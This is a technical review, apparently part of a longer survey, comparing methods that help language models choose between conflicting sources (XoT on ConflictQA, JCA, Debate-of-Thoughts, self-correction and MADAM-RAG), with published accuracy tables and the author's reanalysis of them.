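A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and it may partly detect differences in wording between the two versions. Yang and colleagues therefore tried changing the activations. They found that the combined evidence pulled the model's activations towards those for the first item alone. Pushing the activations back towards the average for all the items raised Llama's accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 19.5% to 38.7% on the questions about time. This suggests that the problem lies partly in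 how the model combines the evidence after reading it. The method needs access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models could not apply it.

A signal inside a model also doesn't necessarily appear in what the model writes. Lai and Huang picked 31 questions about newer events that o4-mini had answered correctly from memory and under Baseline but wrongly under Verify. They asked the model to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It still gave the planted answer 27 times, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

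*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in models that judge answers against a reference answer, some of which were replaced with false ones. The judges were supposed to follow the reference even when it was false. Their error was relying on their memory instead, and stronger prompts did not fully fix it. This is the opposite of the error in FutureBench, but the study also tests whether instructions can settle a conflict.

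The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was false, averaged over four question sets. A random replacement was another answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and a plausible replacement was a believable wrong answer.

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Stronger instructions | 24.2 | 12.3 |
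| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Chain of thought | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 41.1 | 5.7 |

No prompt removed the loss. Step-by-step reasoning helped when the false reference was believable and hurt when it was absurd, perhaps because reasoning brought out more of what GPT-4o knew. Using a newer model made more difference than any prompt. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection. The judges also followed false references more readily when the question concerned a fact that changes quickly. This is encouraging, because it suggests that models rely less on their training for such facts and may therefore accept true documents that are newer than that training.

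Asking a model how sure it is might seem a safer way to make it examine a conflict. In people, stating confidence in a belief can make it harder to change. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether the same is true of six models, using yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful language. GPT-4o wrote a series of persuasive messages for the wrong answer, and after each one the researchers asked the model being tested the question again in a separate request.

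Asking for confidence scores made the models give up their answers sooner, possibly because a model that has just written down its doubts is more likely to change its answer. The models were mostly small or old, and the pressure came from a conversation rather than documents, so the effect may be weaker in current models answering from search results.

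## Choosing among the explained candidates: gains and losses on conflicting sources

Once the model has written a case for New York City and another for Los Angeles, it has to compare them and choose. The defence relies on the model doing this last step, called adjudication, well enough to pick the right city.

ConflictQA gives the model little to distinguish the true candidate from the false one. The evidence comes without dates, publishers or a third source to check against. The model's choice can depend only on what it learned in training, any flaws it detects in the false evidence, and how much weight it gives to triples or text.

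### XoT's scores on ConflictQA

Zhao and colleagues published XoT's scores for six of their twelve models. The tables show each model's percentage score with the direct prompt, which already warned of conflicts, and then with XoT. The first table covers the single-hop questions, which either source can answer.

| Model | False triples, F1 | False triples, EM | False text, F1 | False text, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
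| Qwen3-8B | 21.9 → 46.1 | 7.6 → 13.3 | 76.2 → 55.4 | 52.4 → 21.6 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 29.7 → 36.9 | 13.5 → 9.4 | 67.1 → 48.0 | 47.1 → 18.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.9 → 59.4 | 36.4 → 39.8 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 43.8 → 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 → 63.3 | 32.7 → 43.1 | 70.4 → 63.7 | 46.6 → 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 54.6 → 59.3 | 33.2 → 36.5 | 62.7 → 59.3 | 40.2 → 36.5 |
| o3-mini | 51.0 → 57.4 | 38.0 → 39.8 | 66.7 → 57.8 | 52.6 → 38.8 |

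The second covers the multi-hop questions, which need facts from both sources.

| Model | False triples, F1 | False triples, EM | False text, F1 | False text, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 → 45.1 | 8.1 → 15.6 | 68.7 → 61.1 | 47.0 → 23.7 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 13.3 → 37.8 | 6.5 → 13.0 | 51.8 → 51.0 | 38.1 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.5 → 54.6 | 30.7 → 39.8 | 59.2 → 64.1 | 41.4 → 41.9 |
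| GPT-4o | 51.0 → 61.0 | 33.7 → 42.8 | 61.1 → 67.0 | 44.4 → 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 55.4 → 57.6 | 37.0 → 42.6 | 56.3 → 61.8 | 39.3 → 43.7 |
| o3-mini | 46.1 → 53.4 | 37.7 → 40.2 | 60.0 → 62.2 | 48.6 → 46.3 |

With false triples, F1 rose for every model on both kinds of question. With false text, exact match fell for all six models on single-hop questions, but on multi-hop questions it rose for three and fell for three.

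Zhao and colleagues conclude that XoT helps in most cases, and it improved 31 of these 48 scores. They present it as a simple baseline and acknowledge that false text remains a problem, because weaker models cannot assess how reliable a passage is. They think reasoning models gain less because they already process the evidence in a structured way.

They also highlight some large relative gains, such as a 111% rise in Qwen3-8B's F1 with false triples. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because exact match on the same questions rose only from 7.6% to 13.3%. Most of the F1 gain therefore came from replies that were partly right, probably because they gave both answers.

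### When nobody knows which source is false

The defence is for users who don't know whether the triples are false, since anyone who knew they were would remove them. A fair score therefore has to count both directions of conflict. Zhao and colleagues do not combine the two, so the table averages their published exact-match scores, weighting each direction equally.

| Model | Single-hop, direct | Single-hop, XoT | Change | Multi-hop, direct | Multi-hop, XoT | Change |
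|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 17.5 | −12.6 | 27.6 | 19.7 | −7.9 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 30.3 | 13.9 | −16.4 | 22.3 | 18.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.1 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 40.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 42.5 | +2.9 | 39.1 | 44.7 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 36.7 | 36.5 | −0.2 | 38.1 | 43.1 | +5.0 |
| o3-mini | 45.3 | 39.3 | −6.0 | 43.1 | 43.3 | +0.1 |

Only GPT-4o gained from XoT on the single-hop questions. o3-mini with the direct prompt had the highest single-hop average, and XoT lowered it by six points. XoT did better on the multi-hop questions, with clear gains for three models. Its results were also better on mean F1, which rose for all six models on the multi-hop questions, by 3.8 to 11.8 points, and for four of the six on the single-hop ones.

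Equal weights assume that each source is equally likely to be the false one. If the text is false in a share f of conflicts, a prompt's overall score is:

score = f × EM(false text) + (1 − f) × EM(false triples)

Pham and Tran (2026) make the same point in *Don't Pick a Winner* about conflicts between supplied evidence and a model's memory. They prove that any fixed method's score changes linearly with the share of contexts that are correct, so a method can look excellent or terrible depending on that share. In their experiments, none of thirteen existing methods did well with both correct and incorrect contexts.

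For GPT-4o on the single-hop questions, the direct prompt's score rises from 32.7% when the triples are always false to 46.6% when the text is always false. XoT's score barely changes, going from 43.1% to 41.9%, so XoT is the better choice unless the text is false in more than about 69% of conflicts. For o3-mini, that threshold is 11%. A company with a carefully checked database and unreliable web pages would therefore do better with the direct prompt, for either model.

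Zhao and colleagues probably ran XoT with the evidence in only one order, which adds some doubt about GPT-4o's gain of 2.9 points. They say that they averaged two orders unless they specify otherwise, but all twelve of XoT's single-hop exact-match scores correspond to a whole number of questions out of 802. Five of the direct prompt's twelve scores do not, as one would expect from averages of two runs.

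That matters because GPT-4o, prompted directly with false triples, scored 37.9% when the true text came first and 27.4% when it came second. XoT's average gain over a direct prompt in the same order would be 5.1 points if the triples came first, but only 0.7 points if the text came first.

### Finding the truth or trusting triples less

XoT could raise a score by helping the model recognise the true source or by weakening its preference for triples. A weaker preference for triples would help when the triples are false and hurt when the text is false, and most of the single-hop results fit this pattern.

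The earlier estimate of how many replies gave both answers also helps separate these two effects for GPT-4o. It assumes that each question has one right and one wrong answer and that no reply gives anything else. The table covers the replies that gave a single answer.

| GPT-4o's single answers, single-hop questions | Direct (%) | XoT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the triples were false | 48 | 62 |
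| Right when the text was false | 73 | 62 |
| Right overall | 60 | 62 |
| Agreed with the triples overall | 62 | 50 |

On these assumptions, GPT-4o's preference for triples disappeared, but it barely got better at picking the true answer. A model that chose between the sources at random would also treat them evenly, and 50% of its single answers would be right. GPT-4o does better than that under either prompt, so its memory or flaws in the false evidence must help it somewhat. XoT seems to add little to that help.

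The assumptions are not quite true. Even with consistent evidence, GPT-4o's F1 was 3.0 points above its exact match, so some of the gap between the two scores comes from questions with several right answers or from other errors. The same gap was 9.7 points for Qwen3-8B, so its estimates are rougher. But the same evening out appears in DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's results without this calculation, as its exact match with XoT was 36.5% whichever source was false.

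For o3-mini, the preference for triples also disappeared, but the share of single answers that were right fell from about 57% to 54%, and replies with both answers became more common. Qwen3-8B listed the candidates as instructed but often failed to choose between them, giving both answers in an estimated 50% of its replies under XoT, compared with 29% under the direct prompt.

Evening out a preference still has some value. The lower of GPT-4o's two scores rose from 32.7% to 41.9%, which would matter to someone who wants to limit the damage from whichever source is wrong. But this is a smaller benefit than finding the truth, and users could be worse off if the source the model already preferred was usually the better one.

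XoT's results are strongest on the multi-hop questions. By the same calculation, 45% of GPT-4o's single answers to these questions are right under the direct prompt when the triples are false, and 59% when the text is false. Under XoT, these figures rise to 59% and 67%. A weaker preference for one source could not explain both increases.

The gains could come from better judgement, but also from better reasoning about the question itself. The model has to connect the quotation with Nixon before it can say where he died. Writing an explanation for each city may make the model spell out that connection, but an ordinary chain of thought might do the same.

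### Choosing when the right answer is already on the list

ConflictQA combines listing candidates with choosing among them. In *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026) studied only the choosing. They gave models a list that always included the right answer, so the accuracy they report is selection accuracy.

The wrong candidates would be right for a slightly different question. For example, web pages about *Wicked* mention Ariana Grande, from the film, more often than Kristin Chenoweth, from the original Broadway production, so a model asked about the Broadway cast may choose Grande.

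The researchers gave each model up to 20 web pages per question and compared several prompts. One asked for an answer directly, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one told the model to compare the candidates before choosing. Their own method, JCA, has three steps:

1. The model breaks the question into separate requirements, such as a role, a production or a year.
2. For each candidate, it checks every requirement against the pages, marks it as satisfied, violated or not stated, and adds a brief reason.
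3. It compares the resulting reports, without seeing the pages again, and chooses.

The table shows selection accuracy for Llama 4 Scout on two of the three question sets. AmbigQA questions have several similar interpretations, and SituatedQA questions have answers that depend on the date. Hard questions are those where more pages mention a wrong candidate than the right one.

| Prompt | AmbigQA, all (%) | AmbigQA, hard (%) | SituatedQA, all (%) | SituatedQA, hard (%) |
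|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.2 | 75.9 | 62.9 | 47.5 |
| Chain of thought | 87.4 | 82.3 | 74.2 | 64.3 |
| Compare the candidates | 82.9 | 71.1 | 65.9 | 47.1 |
| JCA | 93.3 | 92.5 | 85.5 | 79.8 |

Telling the model to compare the candidates worked worse than a chain of thought in all four columns, and worse than the direct prompt in three. This casts some doubt on XoT's second stage, which gives a similar instruction, although XoT also supplies an explanation for each candidate. The result suggests that a comparison needs definite criteria to be useful.

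The written reasons in JCA's reports helped somewhat. Hsia and colleagues kept the same checks and changed only the last step. On AmbigQA, adding up the marks by a fixed rule gave 85.3%, letting the model compare the marks gave 89.1%, and letting it see the reasons as well gave 93.3%. On SituatedQA the scores were 74.9%, 84.1% and 85.5%, and the final increase could be due to chance. Comparing helped most when the marks left candidates tied, raising accuracy by more than 30 points over the fixed rule. When comparing, the model could also draw on its own knowledge.

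JCA's criteria come from the question, so they would not help when a source gives a false answer. One source names Los Angeles as the place where Nixon died, and another names New York City. Both are cities, so if the model believed both sources, both candidates would meet every requirement. The criteria do catch true evidence about something the question didn't ask, such as the film's cast.

### Adding a critic

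Li and colleagues tested a method closer to XoT, called Debate-of-Thoughts, on questions whose prompts included both correct and false passages. Like XoT, it lists candidates and argues for each, but a critic then attacks every candidate before a judge scores them.

Their example is the official men's marathon record. One source gives Eliud Kipchoge's 1:59:40 from a special event in Vienna, another gives his 2:01:09 from Berlin in 2022, and a third gives Kelvin Kiptum's 2:00:35 from Chicago in 2023. All three times are real. The critic objects that the Vienna run was unofficial and that the Berlin record is out of date, which leaves Kiptum's time. XoT's first stage would generate an argument for each of the three times, so these objections would have to come from the second stage.

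The table gives accuracy on two question sets with both correct and false passages in the prompt.

| Model | Prompt | MuSiQue (%) | SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain of thought | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Debate-of-Thoughts | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chain of thought | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Debate-of-Thoughts | 72.8 | 81.9 |

These gains of 10 to 15 points are the best evidence that a model can choose well among candidates after arguing about them. Both sides of the conflict are text, so a weaker preference for triples can't explain the improvement. The models are also about the same size as the ones that XoT harmed most.

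The critic may be the most important part of the method. Li and colleagues removed different parts of the method from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to follow it. The full method averaged 82.4% over five tests, compared with 78.7% without the judge, 75.6% without the list of candidates, and 71.7% without any debate. The average was lowest, at 69.4%, when they removed only the critic, so that the model argued for each candidate and never against it.

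That last version most resembles XoT. One-sided arguments did worse than no arguments, which would be expected if arguing for a wrong answer makes it easier to accept. However, the comparison comes from a trained model, and a model prompted to follow the same steps could behave differently.

### What else could settle the choice

A model's own certainty is a poor guide when a false passage is clear and direct. *LODESTAR* (2026) examines a rule in which the model generates an answer from each retrieved passage and keeps the passage whose answer it produced with the least uncertainty. The answer from the chosen passage scored zero on exact match in 59.6% of cases. Some of those failures were probably unavoidable, because no passage led to the right answer.

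Models also use information about the sources when they have it, though not always the most relevant part. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting written summaries, numerical data and outside forecasts, and found that they followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable. XoT's explanations may leave out both how recent a source is and how reliable it is.

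Pham and Tran set out what a good choice needs. In their analysis, at most one of two conflicting answers is right. Applied to the Nixon question, with E standing for everything the model can observe, it gives:

log [P(triple right | E) / P(text right | E)] = log [P(triple right) / P(text right)] + log [P(E | triple right) / P(E | text right)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which reflects how often each source is right in conflicts like this one. The second is the evidence, which is zero for any observation that is equally likely whichever source is right. Disagreement alone is such an observation, so noticing it does not help determine which source is right.

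They checked this on an existing method that gives more weight to the supplied context the further it diverges from the model's memory. When the context was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was not. The size of the disagreement therefore did not indicate which source to believe.

Their own system gets further evidence from the model's memory. It asks the model six times for facts relevant to the question and counts how often each fact recurs, on the theory that facts the model has learned recur more consistently than its guesses. On questions it could answer unaided, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters got 8.2% right when given a plain prompt with a wrong context, and 67.0% right when the prompt included its own notes.

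This effect is far larger than any of XoT's, and it comes from adding evidence, whereas XoT only rearranges the evidence already given. In XoT, the model can use its memory only when it makes the final choice.

The approach depends on the model knowing the answer. On a set of housing-law questions where the model knew little, the full system did worse than a plain prompt. The system also uses a trained component to estimate how likely each candidate is to be right. On a new collection of passages, this component gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

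### The missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues tested XoT only on conflicting evidence, but a developer who adopts it would probably use it on every question. Liu, Ning and colleagues, in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that up to 25% of unambiguous questions return conflicting pages in a Google search. At that rate, GPT-4o's average gain of 2.9 points on single-hop conflicts would amount to 0.7 points over all questions, and a one-point loss on the other 75% would cancel it. Such a loss is plausible because a model told to list candidates may add a weak alternative to a question that has only one supported answer. Similarly, Li and colleagues tested their method with only false passages, where it roughly matched the model's score with no documents, but did not test it with only correct ones.

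A second comparison would be between XoT and chain-of-thought prompting. Zhao and colleagues tested both on ConflictQA but plotted the chain-of-thought scores in separate charts. Chain-of-thought prompting also helped more reliably against false triples than against false text, so much of XoT's effect might come from the extra reasoning and little from the list.

XoT also makes the model write more, so a fair comparison would allow the competing method as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Splitting the work into separate stages may also help, apart from the extra tokens. When Hsia and colleagues had two models carry out all of JCA's steps in a single reply, accuracy fell by about 4 to 10 points on the full question sets. No one has run the equivalent test on XoT.

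ConflictQA also does not vary how many separate sources repeat a falsehood. Hsia and colleagues tested something close to this with near misses. They kept the question and the candidates fixed and shifted the supporting passages from the right answer to the wrong one. In all 15 combinations of prompt and question set, the model then chose the near miss more often, by a factor of 1.4 to 9.7. JCA was not clearly less affected than simpler prompts. If a planted claim appears on several pages, XoT's explanation for it could draw on all of them, and XoT has no step that checks whether the pages are independent.

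XoT may help the newest models less. Zhao and colleagues published no XoT results for GPT-5.1, although it was one of the twelve models in the benchmark. On the hard questions, JCA beat a chain of thought by 7.1 to 20.6 points with the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, but by only 1.0 to 2.9 points with the reasoning version, a lead that could be due to chance. *IRB* (2026) found that leading models often detect when retrieved text is irrelevant and either decline to answer or rely on their own correct knowledge. This doesn't show that they would also resist ConflictQA's false passages, because a fluent falsehood is harder to dismiss than irrelevant text.

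Nobody seems to have replicated XoT's results yet. Papers that report scores on "ConflictQA" can be mistaken for replications, because an older dataset has the same name. *EvidentialRAG*, for example, uses the older one, which Xie and colleagues built mainly to study conflicts between supplied evidence and a model's memory.

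## Rethinking an answer already given

Rethinking means asking a model to reconsider or refine an answer it has already given, once or over several rounds. The simplest way is to ask, "Are you sure?" A user might ask this after the model has read the false passage and answered that Nixon died in Los Angeles.

A listing prompt makes the model set out New York City and Los Angeles before it chooses either. A model that rethinks has already chosen, and its prompt still contains the false passage. If the first answer was wrong, the prompt also contains the model's own repetition of the false claim. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can sway a model, so that answer might act as further support for Los Angeles. Rethinking has one advantage when the first answer was right, because the model can keep it, whereas a listing prompt would make it argue for the wrong city as well.

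### A request, a critique or a debate

The simplest way to have a model rethink an answer is to ask the question again with the earlier answer still in the conversation. In critique and rewrite, the model writes what is wrong with its answer and then revises it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) trace the history of this method in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, including Self-Refine (2023), which repeats the critique and revision several times. In a debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers or a summary of them, and may then change their own.

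Stav and colleagues distinguish all this from correction with outside feedback, such as a new search or the result of running a program. A new search might turn up a reliable page about Nixon's death, but the improvement would then come from the page. They also note that some early successes relied on the answer key. If the model revises only the answers that the key shows are wrong, it can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

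### When a second look pays

A harmful revision changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision does the opposite. Let A be the model's initial accuracy, h the share of its right answers that it spoils, and b the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Its accuracy after rethinking is then:

A′ = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)b

Rethinking therefore raises accuracy only if:

(1 − A)b > Ah

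*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derived an equivalent equation and measured both rates for eleven models by simply asking them the question again. Two of its results on school mathematics show how the equation works. All figures are percentages, and the middle columns give shares of all questions.

| Model | A | h | b | Right answers lost, Ah | Wrong answers corrected, (1 − A)b | A′ |
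|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 92.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did, but its accuracy still fell. It started with almost 15 right answers for every wrong one, so it would have needed to correct about 47% of its errors to break even. Both models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones, and breaking even gets harder as first answers improve.

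The condition is equivalent to A < b / (b + h). For Llama3-8B on these problems, the threshold is about 84%. A false document in the prompt would probably lower the threshold by making the model more likely to keep a wrong answer and to abandon a right one.

Rewording the request mostly trades one kind of revision for the other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama3-8B and averaged the revision rates over three question sets.

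| Prompt | Harmful revision (%) | Beneficial revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 9.1 | 29.3 |
| Stress confidence in right answers | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| Look for errors | 32.2 | 48.7 |

Looking for errors corrected the most wrong answers, but it also made nearly a third of the right ones wrong. By the equation above, it would have lowered accuracy by about two to five points on each of the three collections, while asking again raised it on all of them.

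More rounds don't necessarily help either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated self-correction on a single question, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that its rates of correcting a wrong answer (b) and abandoning a right one (h) stay fixed. Under these assumptions, the chance of a right answer moves towards b / (b + h), whether or not the first answer was right. If a false passage led a model to correct a wrong answer 10% of the time and abandon a right one 20% of the time, repeated rounds would bring its chance of being right towards one in three.

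One way to protect right answers is to let the model revise only when its confidence is low. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives the condition under which this helps, which depends on how often wrong and right answers each trigger a revision. According to the same study, some apparent corrections are only format repair, where the second attempt fixes the answer's layout but not its content.

Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, trained a small separate program to make this decision. The program uses the model's confidence at each point in its solution to choose whether the model should stop, check its reasoning or try another approach. On competition mathematics, the system averaged about 2.7 steps per problem and matched or beat a vote over 512 attempts with about 190 times fewer tokens. When the program chose with high confidence to stop, the answer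 was right 92.6% of the time.

Confidence is probably a less reliable sign of correctness when the prompt contains a clear false passage. Even in mathematics, confidence started slightly higher in wrong solutions than in right ones and became lower only towards the end.

### Answers that can be checked

Stav and colleagues found that rethinking works best when a model can check its answer against the question. They tested five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on several kinds of task. One was to find values that make a long logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Rethinking removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the questions.

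On two collections of harder reasoning and expert questions, the models changed right answers to wrong ones on up to 13.25% of questions. Most still gained overall, but that is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. On the expert multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned 63% of its right answers, yet its score rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because it had so few right answers to lose. If the questions had five options each, replacing every answer with another at random would have raised its score to about 22%.

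Both cities fit the Nixon question, so a model could check its answer only against the evidence, which would lead it back to the false passage.

Asking for a critique can cause errors, because a model told to look for a problem may find one that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without built-in reasoning reviewed their answers and made 342 worse and only 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it.

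Even a short cue to reconsider can raise accuracy substantially. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. They recorded the model's answer, then ran it again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose by 8.4 points in mathematics, from 32.2% to 40.6%, and by 0.5 points in crosswords. It rose by 0.01 points in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved.

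In the mathematics result, the second answer was right and the first wrong in 50,574 of 320,000 pairs, and the reverse happened in 23,500. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the result is weaker evidence for rethinking than it looks. At the same rates, a model that began with more than about half its answers right would have lost accuracy. Some of the changes were probably also due to chance, since the model chose its words with some randomness in most of the runs.

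The researchers also looked at cases where models changed course without a cue. GPT-4o's mathematics answers were right 33.8% of the time when it had changed its approach midway and 65.8% of the time when it had not. A "wait" in the middle of a model's reasoning is therefore no sign that it has found the right answer. Changing course may not have caused the errors, though, because models may do so mainly on problems they find hard.

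### When other models give the wrong answer

None of those tests was designed to mislead the model. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tried to mislead models with false answers from simulated peers. They gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven collections, covering logic, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then saw answers from six named "people" and answered again. The peers gave no reasons, only short statements such as "I go with (B)".

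In the three main conditions, all six peers were right, all six agreed on the same wrong answer, or three were right while the others each chose a different wrong option. With mixed peers, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers. The share of right answers lost rose to 62.9% when all the peers were wrong, but the share of wrong answers corrected rose only to 51.5% when all were right.

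Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Part of this difference comes from the design. The mixed group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one, so making everyone wrong is a bigger change than making everyone right. They also point out that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. The result is an average, and individual models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether the peers were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer in either direction.

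Titles such as "team leader" added to the pressure. With mixed peers, giving one a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision. In a second test, peers with titles disagreed with the rest. Increasing the number of titled peers from one to five raised the rate at which models switched to the titled peers' answer by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong.

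Qu and colleagues then tried two common remedies. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step in both rounds. In the other, they added a third round, in which the model reflected on the whole conversation and could change its answer again. The figures below combine the results with and without titles.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong (%) | Beneficial revision, all peers right (%) |
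|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 63.9 | 52.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflection | 41.2 | 33.4 |

Reflection reduced both rates by a little over a third, so the models ignored good advice more often as well as bad. The two columns come from different conditions, so they cannot be combined into a single gain figure. Step-by-step reasoning also made the models ignore good advice more often. When all the peers were right, it raised the share of wrong first answers that the models kept from 27.4% to 50.3%.

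Reflection seems to have worked mostly by sending models back to their first answers. That helped against wrong peers because the models had given those answers before anyone tried to mislead them. A model answering from documents has usually read the false source before it first answers, so returning to that answer would often repeat the error. I therefore expect reflection to protect less well against false documents than against wrong peers, though Qu and colleagues did not test documents.

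### Recovering from planted reasoning

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a model that has already gone wrong. The researchers gave five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters questions from mathematics, science and programming. They inserted misleading text into each model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In one condition, the text was a complete but wrong solution to the question. In others, it solved a slightly different question or an unrelated one.

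Without planted text, every model averaged more than 70% accuracy. Every kind of planted text lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points.

Placing the words "But wait, let me think again" directly after the planted text worked better than the instruction. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points when the planted text was a mistaken solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question, but only to about half its normal level at best. Position may explain some of the difference, since the instruction came before the planted reasoning and the cue came where the model had to continue.

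When asked directly, the models could often tell that planted text was useless. The large ones recognised reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly, but still tended to continue it when it appeared as their own. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures on short pieces of this unrelated reasoning. In 29, the model had stopped to reconsider at least once, but had only checked details within the wrong line of reasoning. A model that doubts its answer about Nixon could make the same mistake by carefully rereading the Los Angeles passage without checking whether the passage is true.

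Planted reasoning is a harder test than a false document, because the model can treat a document as someone else's claim. These models are also from early 2025, and newer ones may recover better.

### MADAM-RAG: one agent for each document

A debate can begin with several answers, which brings it closer to listing. Wang and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG to combine the two ideas. It works as follows:

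1. The system gives each document to a separate agent, which here means a separate copy of the same model. Each agent answers the question from its own document and explains why.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and explanations. It writes a combined answer, which may contain several valid answers, and gives its reasons.
3. Each agent receives the aggregator's summary and rereads its own document. It can keep its answer or change it.
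4. The second and third steps repeat until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds.

In the first round, a long passage about Los Angeles can't make an agent drop New York City, because that agent never sees the passage. But the agent with the triple might have to wait for the aggregator's summary to learn that the question is about Nixon.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on RAMDocs, their dataset of 500 ambiguous questions accompanied by documents, some of them false or irrelevant. Each question comes with 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 0.6 support a false one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and false documents contradict correct ones. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

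| Model | Method | FaithEval | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | All documents in one prompt | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | All documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 25.0 |
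| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison. It beat a single prompt by 15.8 to 19.2 points on FaithEval, but by only 1.8 to 5.8 points on RAMDocs. Llama's gain on RAMDocs amounts to nine questions and could easily be chance.

Astute RAG resembles listing. The model writes down what it remembers, sorts this and the documents into internally consistent groups, proposes an answer for each group and then chooses the most reliable. MADAM-RAG's advantage over Astute RAG suggests that debate can beat such a method. But MADAM-RAG's first round also produces a list of candidates, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of rethinking alone.

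Tests of MADAM-RAG's parts suggest that the extra rounds contributed less than the aggregator. On FaithEval, Wang and colleagues credit the aggregator with 19 points and the extra rounds with 5.3. On RAMDocs, adding the aggregator in the first round raised F1 from 59.8% to 68.6%. With the aggregator, the second round raised precision by 1.1 points and the third by less than 0.1, while recall tended to fall slightly. Without it, the extra rounds added much more, 21.1 points of accuracy on FaithEval. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from comparing the answers, which a listing method can do without further rounds.

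More false documents also lowered MADAM-RAG's accuracy, though it stayed ahead of the other two methods. It assigns one copy of the model to each document, so a false claim that appears in three documents has three copies supporting it.

Later tests were less favourable. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and gave it ten Wikipedia passages for each of 921 questions. With no planted documents, the system answered only 56.6% of the questions correctly and failed to answer 41.4%. Three other designs using the same model, including an ordinary single prompt, answered about 92% correctly.

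Unlike the published design, this rebuild had agents read each other's raw answers between rounds instead of a summary, and Korn warns that such differences may have contributed to the failure. The number of documents could also matter. Many of the ten passages may not have contained the answer, and if most agents reply "unknown", they could outweigh one that has found it. Korn did not test this explanation.

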